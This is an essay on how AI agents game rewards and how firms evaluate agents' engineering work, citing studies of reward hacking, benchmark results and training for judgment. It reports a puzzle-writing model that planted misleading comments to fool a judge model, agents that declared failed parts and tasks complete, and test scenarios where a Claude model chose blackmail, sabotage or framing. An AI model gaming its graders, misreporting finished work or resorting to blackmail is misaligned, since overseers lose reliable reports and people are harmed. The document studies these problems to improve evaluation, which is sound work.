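In an older experiment, a program evolved a circuit that was supposed to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but it was a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring omitted the scope condition that the circuit should work by itself and in other rooms. Another program evolved the bodies of simulated creatures for speed. It produced tall, rigid ones that fell over, since falling moves a tall body far in a short time.

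Dharna and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such results are. In each of these three cases, somebody discovered what had happened by looking at the machine or its behavior, though the score alone would have given no reason to look.

### Holding some requirements back

Once someone notices an omission, the easiest remedy is usually to write the missing rule. For the beam, that rule is a limit on sag. Thaman cut the rate of exploits by 88 percent with simple changes to the test environment, such as closing off files the agents did not need to read, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But a developer also needs to know what else is missing.

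A developer can check whether a reward is pushing designs in a bad direction by leaving some requirements out of it and testing the finished designs against them, as Jiang and colleagues did with the rule on beam proportions. For example, training that rewards strength and depth might produce beams that mostly fail a hidden test for sag. Such failures also give some indication of what will happen to requirements that nobody has thought of, provided those resemble the hidden ones.

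Experts have to write requirements that the agent can't use, which is a real drawback if the agent would have designed better with them. A hidden test also becomes less informative when the developer uses it to choose between models. If the developer runs training ten times and keeps the model that does best on the test, the model has been selected partly for passing it. Replacing the test means finding more requirements.

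Moving hidden tests into the visible set doesn't reliably close the gap either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help when an agent can do the work and lacks only the incentive.

### Scoring designs with an expert rubric

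Developers can also reward a model according to a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. An expert writes the rubric, and a language model usually scores the work against it. A rubric can include open terms such as "easy to maintain", which no simple program can check, so developers can use it to reward qualities that codes leave to judgment.

When a rubric adds up points, high scores on some criteria can make up for failing another. Suppose a rubric for the 200 mm beam gives up to 5 points for low cost, 3 for limited sag and 2 for easy installation. The light beam earns 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 points. A beam that meets the sag limit uses nearly four times as much steel and might earn 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Training would favor the beam that sags too much, even though the rubric mentions sag. The expert could make the limit a condition for earning any points, but then someone has to choose a number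 for the limit, as with an ordinary rule.

An agent can also exploit the judge. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills they required. The first began adding comments that described trivial puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the second labeled them accordingly. The researchers fixed this by showing the judge only the program itself. An engineering judge might similarly accept a confident design report without checking the drawings. Human judges watching a robot hand on a screen also gave it credit for grasping an object when it had only moved between the object and the camera.

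Rubrics also take expert time to write. They are probably most useful for qualities that experts recognize easily but can't express as a measurement, as long as the judge sees the actual design.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In symbols,

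P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal) × P(true goal).

The last term is how likely the agent thinks each goal was beforehand. The term before it is how likely a designer with that goal would have been to write this reward. Suppose an engineer wrote the strength-only reward after trying it on short beams that were 200 mm deep and spanned 2 meters. At full stress such a beam sags 5.5 mm, just inside the 5.6 mm limit. On those beams the reward would have worked equally well for an engineer who cared about sag and for one who didn't, so the agent can't infer from it which of them wrote it. On an 8-meter span the two goals lead to very different beams. A cautious agent would choose a beam that serves both goals, or ask the engineer which one was intended.

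Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report experiments suggesting that the method can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the method's requirements. The stated reward must work well in the situations the designer tried, and the agent must start with a range of possible goals and be able to calculate which are likely. An agent can consider sag only if sag is among those possibilities. A language model has read about sagging beams, but a convention that a dozen people know is unlikely to be among the possibilities it considers. Caution also costs money, because a beam that serves both goals at this depth takes almost four times as much steel, even if the engineer never cared about sag.

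### Staying close to known designs

A developer can subtract a penalty for every departure from a design that has worked before:

reward = −c(x) − k × (distance from the known design)

Penalizing distance from a known design protects qualities that nobody listed, because the known design already has them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitably chosen reward can rise only when the person benefits. They also note that it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. The developer has to choose a measure of distance, which will also leave things out, and the penalty's weight, k. If k is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the agent returns the old design.

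The old design may also be wrong for the new job. The agent that enlarged the ammonia plant left the pipes as they were, and a penalty on changes would have encouraged it to do so. The welded joints that cracked at Northridge were a very familiar design. A strong penalty also discourages discoveries. One program in *AI Finds A Way* searched for arrangements of laboratory equipment that would link light particles in complex ways. Its author believed his equipment could reach nine dimensions at most, but the program found a way to reach ten, using a technique he had never heard of. A penalty on changes suits routine work, where a good precedent exists and little has changed.

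Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider having a person revise the reward as the work proceeds. In the recommendation service example, someone who checked when all four amounts had reached 5 could have stopped the machine there. Their proof requires that the person reward the attributes that matter most at each stage, and that the machine not waste resources or change things faster than the person can respond. The last condition is the hardest for an engineering firm to meet. An agent can revise a beam a hundred times while the engineer is away, so the firm would have to make the agent wait or leave most revisions unreviewed.

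## Grading agents' engineering work by tests and by expert review

A firm deciding whether to use an AI agent needs to know how good the agent's designs are. The checks that guided the agent's work or supplied its reward can't show this, because the agent has already fitted its designs to them. The firm needs a separate evaluation, in which the agent does a set of tasks and someone grades the results.

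There are three common ways to turn a finished design into a score. An automated test is a program that measures the design and usually passes it only if it meets every criterion. A rubric gives points for each item on a written list. In an expert review, an engineer studies the design and decides whether to accept it. For the clinic canopy, the three methods could catch and miss different faults:

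| Method | Fault it could catch | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | A beam half an inch too deep, in any of a thousand designs | No allowance for a sign, because nobody wrote a test for it |
| Rubric applied by an AI model | Confusing drawings, if the list mentions clarity | No allowance for a sign, if the list doesn't mention one |
| Expert review | No allowance for a sign, even if nobody listed it | A small arithmetic error deep in the calculations |

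An expert can mark a design down for a problem nobody thought of when setting up the evaluation. An AI model could also review designs without a list, but its verdict would depend on whether it knows about signs, which is the kind of thing the firm is trying to find out. But expert review is slow and expensive, and two experts may disagree.

### Software changes that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared tests with expert review using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent writes a change to the software, and automated tests check whether it works. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers came from three of the projects, and the changes addressed 95 of the problems.

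The maintainers reviewed the changes on the website they normally use for reviews, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each one. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

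After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with about 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but this difference was too small and uncertain to rely on.

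Some objections concerned quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's standards. Others were that a change broke another part of the software or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but the maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

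The 24 points therefore reflect inadequate tests as well as missing judgment. A project's conventions are often unwritten, but "fix the reported problem" is an explicit requirement, and in those cases the tests did not check it properly.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected can read the comments and try again. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The grading was lenient in one way, since METR told the maintainers not to penalize changes that came without new tests. The changes were also small, with the human-written ones averaging about 17 lines. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

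### Where tests and written criteria go wrong

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 of the problems and found one where the tests had rejected valid work. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors happen. In one task from the same benchmark, a program crashed when a user entered a year that was out of range. Thirteen of the 15 submitted changes extended the program's existing way of handling malformed dates. All 15 failed because the test required the exact text "0-0-0", which did not appear in the problem report.

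Gerek and colleagues graded software changes without running them. An AI agent read the project as it stood before the change and wrote a rubric for the task. Another model marked each criterion by reading the change. When one change had passed the tests and another had failed on the same problem, the passing one scored higher on the rubric about 83 percent of the time. Writing a rubric typically cost 25 cents, and grading a change cost half a cent.

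The rubric sometimes caught faults that the tests missed. One change fixed the reported problem by removing a mechanism that other parts of the software needed. It passed every test but failed a rubric criterion that covered that mechanism. The change scored 0.08 out of 1 on the rubric, although some of the other criteria it failed were questionable.

The AI judge also made mistakes that a test would not. It gave 0.94 to a change with a malformed line that stopped the software from loading. It gave 0.76 to three changes and 0.24 to a fourth that did exactly the same thing. The choice of criteria affected scores even more than the judge's inconsistency did. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a change's score moved by about 0.11 on average.

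Tests and rubrics tend to give wrong results on different designs, so a firm could use both and send an engineer only the designs that pass one and fail the other. This would save expert time, but it wouldn't catch the missing sign if neither the tests nor the rubric checked for it.

### Benchmarks for engineering software

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies automated tests to physical engineering. Its benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 professional applications for mechanical design, simulation, manufacturing, building modeling, electronics and 3D graphics. Agents operate the real software by typing commands or clicking on the screen.

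Engineers wrote the instructions, a reference solution and the acceptance criteria for each task. An AI model turned the criteria into checking programs, which the engineers reviewed. The team also tested these programs on correct solutions that differed from the reference and on deliberately flawed ones. Each program opens the agent's output files and checks, for example, the position of a hole or the connections in a circuit. In most tasks, a design scores only if it meets every criterion. In optimization tasks, such as making a part lighter, a design that meets all the constraints gets a score between 0 and 1 for how good it is.

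The team tested seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the tasks. Agents did worst when they had to carry a design through several applications, succeeding in 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when an agent moved it to another program.

Four of the engineering problems came in two versions. The first prescribed the applications, the order of the steps and the intermediate files, and all 28 attempts at it failed. In the second, the agents chose their own software and the checker tested only the final design, and 13 of 28 attempts succeeded. A low score can therefore reflect the prescribed procedure more than the quality of the finished design. A firm may still need the procedure, because colleagues work from the intermediate files.

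When the two strongest models failed, they had usually declared the job complete. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87 percent of its failures and Claude Opus 5 in 74 percent. In one case, the agent had cut a channel into the wrong face of a part.

EngiWorld mostly measures whether agents meet explicit requirements. Choosing an application or reading a drawing takes some judgment, but the score depends only on criteria written beforehand. The tested agents often missed even stated requirements. Stronger models have come out since, but even a perfect score would not show that an agent supplies what a brief leaves out.

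### Parts that agents called finished

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured how often agents report that a part is finished when it isn't. They set 13 tasks involving simple mechanical parts such as washers, flanges and brackets. The agent writes a program that builds each part as a 3D model, and software measures the models against a total of 122 checks. A silent failure is a valid 3D part that the agent calls finished although it fails at least one check.

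Four models made 156 attempts in each of several arrangements. When an agent wrote the program and submitted it, 22 of the 156 parts (14.1 percent) were silent failures. In another arrangement, the agent received measurements of its part but not the targets, and it had to see the final version's measurements before it could declare the part finished. This arrangement produced 5 silent failures (3.2 percent).

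To find out what had helped, the team gave the agents the same measurements but let them declare a part finished before measuring its latest version. There were then 14 silent failures, up from 5 when the agents had to measure first. That difference could be due to chance, but the requirement clearly made the agents' claims more reliable. With it, 96 percent of the parts they called finished were correct, compared with 68 percent without it.

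Measurements did not prevent every mistake. One agent made a bushing, a metal sleeve, with a hole 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. The agent noted the discrepancy in its final message but still called the part done.

The automated grader had gaps too. It originally accepted a plate with four holes that stopped 5 mm into 8 mm of metal, because it did not check their depth. After the team tightened the checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 went from pass to fail and none from fail to pass.

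This benchmark is designed to leave almost nothing to judgment, since every requirement is written in the task and has a check. Its silent failures are ordinary errors that an agent could find by measuring. Requiring the agent to measure before finishing would help little with the canopy, because it could measure the beam perfectly and still never think of a sign.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the tasks as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch applied the standards it expects of human work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

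In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Under hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task, because a report can earn most of the points and be unfit to publish.

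In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. It is hard to write a test for whether a report emphasizes the right finding, so this study comes closer to measuring judgment than the engineering benchmarks do. But it covered research and graphics rather than engineering, and the organization had a stake in the result because it was asking whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

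### A rubric that needed more explanation

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an AI judge to grade software as people do. They rebuilt 129 tasks from real requests to software agents, including the files the users had started with. To decide what to grade, they studied people's explanations for preferring one result to another. Of these explanations, 58.5 percent mentioned whether the result did everything the user had asked, and 33.8 percent mentioned whether it ran. Experts turned these concerns into 11 criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and weighted them by importance.

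Two people with at least two years of software development experience graded a trial set of 56 results, and the team revised the rubric's wording where they disagreed. A third person then read both sets of grades, inspected the work and decided the final grades. When the team gave the same rubric to the AI judge, its grades did not match the human grades well enough. Over several rounds, the team kept the criteria and weights but added instructions on what evidence to look for, how to tell a serious defect from a minor one, and how to avoid penalizing one defect under two headings.

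The human graders had managed without those instructions because, as Shi and colleagues explain, people can draw on professional experience to decide whether a defect matters or a design suits the project. The rubric, like an engineering code, was incomplete because it assumed a competent reader. Some of what it left out was unwritten convention, which the team could add after seeing the judge's mistakes.

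Whether the longer version was enough depends on how one measures agreement. The AI judge agreed with the final human grades 93.0 percent of the time on whether a result was usable at all, compared with 92.9 percent for the two human graders. But if nearly every result is usable, two graders will usually agree even if neither looks at the work. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

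The agreement statistic κ is 1 when two graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If each grader passes 90 percent of designs at random, they will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two graders with those pass rates agree on 84 percent, κ is only 0.11, or (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82).

Using all three grades, the weighted average of κ was as follows:

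| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| The two human graders with each other | 0.34 |
| AI judge with the two human graders | 0.14 |
| Human graders with the final grades | 0.54 |
| AI judge with the final grades | 0.17 |

The third row favors the human graders, because the person who set the final grades had read theirs. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and the judge did worse there too. On the design of the software's structure, the judge agreed with the final grades almost as closely as the humans did. It was far behind them on whether a program ran and how easy it was to use, perhaps because it had trouble gathering the evidence. But it was just as far behind on how efficiently a program used time and memory, which it could assess by reading the program.

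Spelling out a rubric therefore helped, but did not replace an experienced grader. More rounds might close the gap, or the judge might do well on the trial set and then a different kind of project might expose new omissions in the rubric. The low agreement between the human graders also suggests that they had no clear shared standard to write down for some criteria.

### When experts disagree

Experts may reject sound work because they would have done it differently. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had already accepted. If they disagree that much about human work, their verdicts on AI work should be interpreted cautiously.

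A human baseline partly corrects for reviewers' harshness. If reviewers reject a third of good changes no matter who wrote them, dividing the AI models' acceptance rate by the 68 percent human baseline removes the effect. The correction fails if reviewers are harsher on AI-written work, which is why METR did not tell them who had written each change. Reviewers may still guess the author from the style. METR's maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human-written changes and accepted them for that reason, which would have raised the baseline and made the AI models look worse than they were.

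The maintainers had also estimated how far each change had progressed toward being acceptable. Human-written changes averaged about 90 percent, so many of the rejections of human-written changes probably concerned finishing touches. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a change as a success if it passed the tests and was rated above 80 percent. The AI models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores, so objections to small details don't explain most of the gap.

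Disagreement can also expose a fault in the task. To audit their automated grader, Rodrigues and colleagues had a practicing mechanical engineer, who was also a co-author, judge 81 of the parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The engineer agreed with the grader on 82.7 percent of them (κ = 0.64). Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket, with a base of 60 by 40 mm and an upright wall 8 mm thick. If the wall stands on the base, the bracket is 40 mm deep, but if the wall is attached to the outside edge, the bracket is 48 mm deep. The grader used 40 mm as the correct depth, which Rodrigues and colleagues defend as standard practice for such brackets, but the engineer had read the description the other way. Without this task, κ rises to 0.87.

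An automated grader alone would have counted the 48 mm brackets as errors by the agents. The engineer read the description differently, which showed the team that it was ambiguous. A good agent would have asked which depth the customer wanted, but the benchmark gave no credit for asking.

It also helps to ask reviewers for their reasons, especially what would go wrong if someone built the design as drawn. Another engineer can check a consequence such as "The fitter can't reach the valve", but "I would have put the pump on the left" gives them no consequence to check. A second reviewer can then look at the reasons without knowing who gave them.

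High agreement among experts doesn't prove they are right. Before the Northridge earthquake, a panel of structural engineers would probably have approved the welded joints that cracked, and κ would have been close to 1.

### What an evaluation of judgment would need

An evaluation can detect missing judgment only if its tasks require judgment. The brief has to leave out something that a competent engineer would supply or ask about, and the graders have to check for it. The hidden tests in SpecBench, for example, could not detect missing judgment, because the specification stated everything the tests required.

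But an agent that fails such a task may simply be bad at designing beams. To separate the two explanations, evaluators can prepare a short brief and a full brief for the same job, and give both versions to people as well. Suppose these were the shares of acceptable canopy designs:

| Designer | Full brief | Short brief |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 90% | 40% |
| Engineers at the firm | 95% | 90% |
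| Engineers at other firms | 95% | 60% |

The agent does well with the full brief, so it can design a canopy. With the short brief its success rate falls by 50 points, so it lacks something that the full one supplies. Outside engineers' success rate falls by 35 points, which suggests that much of the missing knowledge is specific to the firm, such as its habit of allowing for a sign. The firm can write that down. The other 15 points roughly measure what a competent outside engineer would have supplied and the agent did not. Each agent session and each engineer should see only one version of a job, because the full brief reveals what the short one omits.

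The agent should be able to ask questions of someone who answers as a client would. It should also be able to revise its work after comments, and the revision should be graded separately. In Trace2Eval, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised its score from 76.9 to 96.1 percent in one setup when it received specific criticism, but only to 82.6 percent when given the original request again. The same AI judge graded both versions using the rubric behind the criticism, so part of the gain may come from satisfying that judge. Still, the separate grade helps distinguish agents that need a reviewer to point out faults from agents that can't fix them even then and should be given other work.

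At least two reviewers should grade each design, without knowing who made it or what the automated tests found. Evaluators can also test the reviewers, much as Gao and colleagues tested their checkers. The evaluators can include sound but unusual designs, to see who rejects anything unfamiliar, and designs with a known fault. The people who add the faults should not have seen the tests, or they may add only faults that the tests cover, as happened at first with the ammonia plant.

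Reviewers also need to see how the agent reached its result, since an agent can arrive at a good design by luck. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 software solutions that had passed the tests. In 10.7 percent of them, the agent had worked poorly, for instance by blindly repeating failed attempts or never checking the result. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across models. These figures depend on the threshold the researchers set for poor work, and their score partly reflects how closely an attempt resembles other successful ones, so it may penalize a good but unusual method. For an engineering task, a list of the agent's assumptions and the reasons for them may be more useful, provided reviewers check it against the calculations.

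Grading engineering work takes a lot of expert time, which limits the number of tasks. If an agent succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 percent. With 50 successes in 100 tasks, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent, but engineers have five times as many designs to review.

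## Whether agents can learn engineering judgment

An AI agent never works from written rules alone, because developers train its model on an enormous amount of text, including maintenance manuals, accident reports, court rulings and online discussions in which fitters complain about valves they can't reach. A code may not mention room for a wrench, but a model trained on thousands of such complaints may leave room anyway. It would then follow a norm that nobody wrote as a rule, much as a young engineer picks up colleagues' unstated habits. This is the strongest objection to the worry that an agent given a code and a short brief will lack the rest of engineering practice.

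Some direct evidence supports the objection, though it comes from academic publishing. Journal editors decide which ideas deserve attention, but nobody has managed to write down how they do it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, gave language models further training on journals' publication decisions. They tested models on short descriptions of management research in four tiers of quality. Eleven leading models without the extra training barely beat chance. Gong and colleagues report that the trained models judged better than both those models and human experts. Models can therefore learn a standard from a record of decisions, even if the people who made the decisions never put it into words.

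But the eleven leading models did not learn the standard from the many management papers they had presumably read. Learning it required training on a record of what editors had accepted, which also contains the editors' fashions and mistakes. A model trained in the same way on building approvals from before the 1994 Northridge earthquake would have learned to approve the welded joints that cracked in it.

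### The case for experience

Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, doubts that machines can acquire the collective kind from text. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that no computer will be as fluent in a language as people are until it participates fully in human society. He has since acknowledged that language models handle language well, but he still distinguishes between learning from the internet and growing up among people.

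Collins's own career complicates the argument, because it suggests that people can pick up a good deal of judgment without handling the equipment. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their physics. In a 2006 test, most of the physicists who compared his written answers with a real physicist's could not tell which were his. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language that someone can gain without practicing in the field. But the physicists could correct Collins when he got something wrong, whereas a model learns mostly from text that people wrote for one another.

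The software engineer Mary Shaw is more concerned about what the text omits. In *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), she argues that models learn only from the "digital shadows" of reality, which contain few traces of designers' intentions or experts' unspoken knowledge. She once visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The change gave the company less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been anticipating problems from new smells and changes of sound as they walked around, and these didn't reach the control room.

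She also retells a case in which engineers and programmers understood the same requirement differently. The computer controlling a reactor was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The engineers meant that the temperature and pressure should stay steady, but the programmers took "controlled variables" to mean settings such as the valve's position. The valve therefore stayed open, and the reactor overheated.

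In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (Prevatt, 2026), a professor of civil engineering argues that engineers develop judgment over years of responsibility for real projects, as they see how structures age and fail.

### Which claims can be tested

These arguments combine predictions about what agents will get wrong with views about what judgment is and who should exercise it:

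| Claim | What tests could show | What tests could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment needs physical experience | Whether agents miss faults that people with site experience catch | Whether a system without a body can "really" understand a building |
| Judgment needs membership of a profession | Whether agents interpret open terms as practitioners do, and keep up when practice changes | Whether an agent can count as a colleague |
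| Judgment needs exposure to consequences | Whether training on the results of past designs improves new ones | Whether someone with nothing to lose should make decisions about other people's safety |

The plant in Shaw's example could install microphones and gas detectors, give their readings to an agent and compare its warnings with those of operators on their rounds. If the agent did as well, operators' senses would not be essential to that job. Whether an agent without human senses has judgment would then depend on how the word is used, which a company buying a monitoring system can ignore. The company would still have to consider who should decide about other people's safety, which has to be settled by law even if agents outperform engineers on every test.

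### Choosing experiments better than experts

The most impressive result for an AI model on a task that takes judgment comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose AI research experiments and interpret the results. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the software and ran it. This kept programming skill from deciding the outcome. Models attempted eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data, with up to 40 hours on one powerful chip for each attempt.

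Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave them the same second model and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours on the chip to match a result that took the best expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

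The tasks suited this kind of search because scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and researchers and models could see how well each attempt had done before planning the next. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two older models. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. One of these models, Claude Opus 5.0, often responded by guessing what the hidden test contained and building its own version from public data, as a sensible researcher might.

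The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest ones first repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, then discarded any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the experts' did either.

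In physical engineering, TasteVal is most relevant where a reliable simulator gives a quick answer, such as sizing a beam. An agent could plausibly become better than engineers at deciding which frames or pipe routes to simulate next. But no simulator gives a quick score for how easy a plant will be to maintain after 20 years.

Models do less well when they have to decide what is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and human researchers would score an estimated 77 percent. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

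*IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 research proposals from six models. The models chose the same topics and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that the researchers went on to pursue. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals were AI-written, gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas found in no human paper, which suggests that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

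None of these tests involved a physical design. An engineer also has to choose between, say, a steel and a timber canopy before anyone can calculate much, and the field studies of structural engineers suggest that codes help least at that stage.

### Learning reasons instead of examples

An agent also has to apply what it has learned to jobs unlike those in its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this for ethical conduct. They placed an older Claude model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 percent of cases. They then trained copies of it on different material:

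| Training material | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |

The team then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, but 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples with reasoning. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

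The advice differed from the test-like examples in more ways than the reasons it gave, so the reasons may not explain all of the improvement. But the experiment suggests a way to train engineering agents. A developer could train a model on a thousand approved canopy drawings and on conversations in which a senior engineer explains why a draft is unacceptable, then test it on a different task, such as a pump layout.

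Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved because nearly all of its training in harmless behavior consisted of conversations without tools. This was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could act. A model might likewise explain perfectly why a valve needs clearance, then leave none when it routes the pipes. A firm should therefore test an agent on design work as well as on questions about design.

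Later in the year, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also tried methods that did not carry over well before finding some that did.

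Both are about conduct, which is only part of engineering judgment. They are relevant to whether an agent mentions that the clay tiles are heavier than the standard roof weight allows or finishes the job without saying so. But they reveal little about whether it can tell how much snow will land on a roof three stories below a parapet, since a well-meaning agent can still lack the knowledge.

### What engineering records leave out

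If models can learn unwritten norms from engineering records, what those records contain matters a great deal. Firms usually keep the final drawings and tidied calculations and discard most drafts. The files show which beam the firm chose, but not which three it rejected or why. Software projects have a similar problem. According to Shaw, researchers at a 2026 conference used AI to reconstruct designs from finished programs, and largely recovered the parts and their connections but not the ideas behind them.

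Some of this can be recovered. Shaw distinguishes tacit context from implicit context, which a reader could in principle infer from other information. One commercial tool is meant to reconstruct the reasons for decisions from a software team's notes and discussions. An engineering firm could do the same with emails and marked-up drawings, if it kept them and its clients agreed.

It is harder to find out how a design performed over decades, because the design file normally ends when construction does. If the canopy beam has sagged after 30 years, the building's owner may know, but the firm probably doesn't. Serious failures are also rare. If a firm has built 500 canopies and 2 percent later gave trouble, it has only 10 bad outcomes to learn from, and each may have had a different cause.

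Human engineers have much the same difficulty, which weakens the argument from experience. Prevatt observes that practicing engineers typically work on one new project at a time, while researchers study damage across many buildings and decades. After a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers identified practical ways to make houses more resistant to extreme wind. Later studies confirmed that these reduce damage, but model building codes and standard construction practice still do not systematically include them. A model trained on the research may therefore have information that a builder with 30 years' experience lacks. But its training data may also include far more drawings of ordinary houses than papers about tornadoes, and it may design an ordinary house unless someone asks for a more wind-resistant one.

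### Training like an apprenticeship

A developer could try to give an agent something like an apprenticeship. The agent would get incomplete briefs and someone to ask about them. An experienced engineer would comment on its drafts and explain each rejection. The agent would then follow each job through the fabricator's questions, the inspector's findings and later repairs. It would need further training or saved notes to apply what it learned to the next job. An expert commenting on a draft can bring up knowledge they didn't think to include in a guidance file.

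The comments would be expensive. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 drafts would take an engineer 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. But a firm can copy a trained agent as often as it likes, whereas it has to train each human apprentice from scratch.

Learning from how projects turn out would take much longer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions at branching points in long tasks, some from software projects. Giving the models more time to reason did not make their choices more accurate, which suggests that the evidence for the right choice emerged only in later work. If physical design is similar, thinking harder at the start won't be enough, and an agent will have to see how projects turned out. A computer can simulate 50 years of storms on a structure in an afternoon, but only with the effects that somebody has included. A simulation of the Millennium Bridge made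 before it opened would probably have left out the way pedestrians fall into step with a swaying deck.

### Where experienced reviewers will come from

Most proposals for using agents in engineering rely on experienced people to review the work. Prevatt worries that firms will stop producing such people. The tasks AI handles most readily, such as load calculations, connection checks and code compliance, are also common work for junior engineers. If an agent does them, or a firm splits them among many people, a junior engineer has fewer chances to follow a problem from the first sketch to the finished building. The firm still has its drawings and reports, and its results may look adequate for years while its engineers understand less and less.

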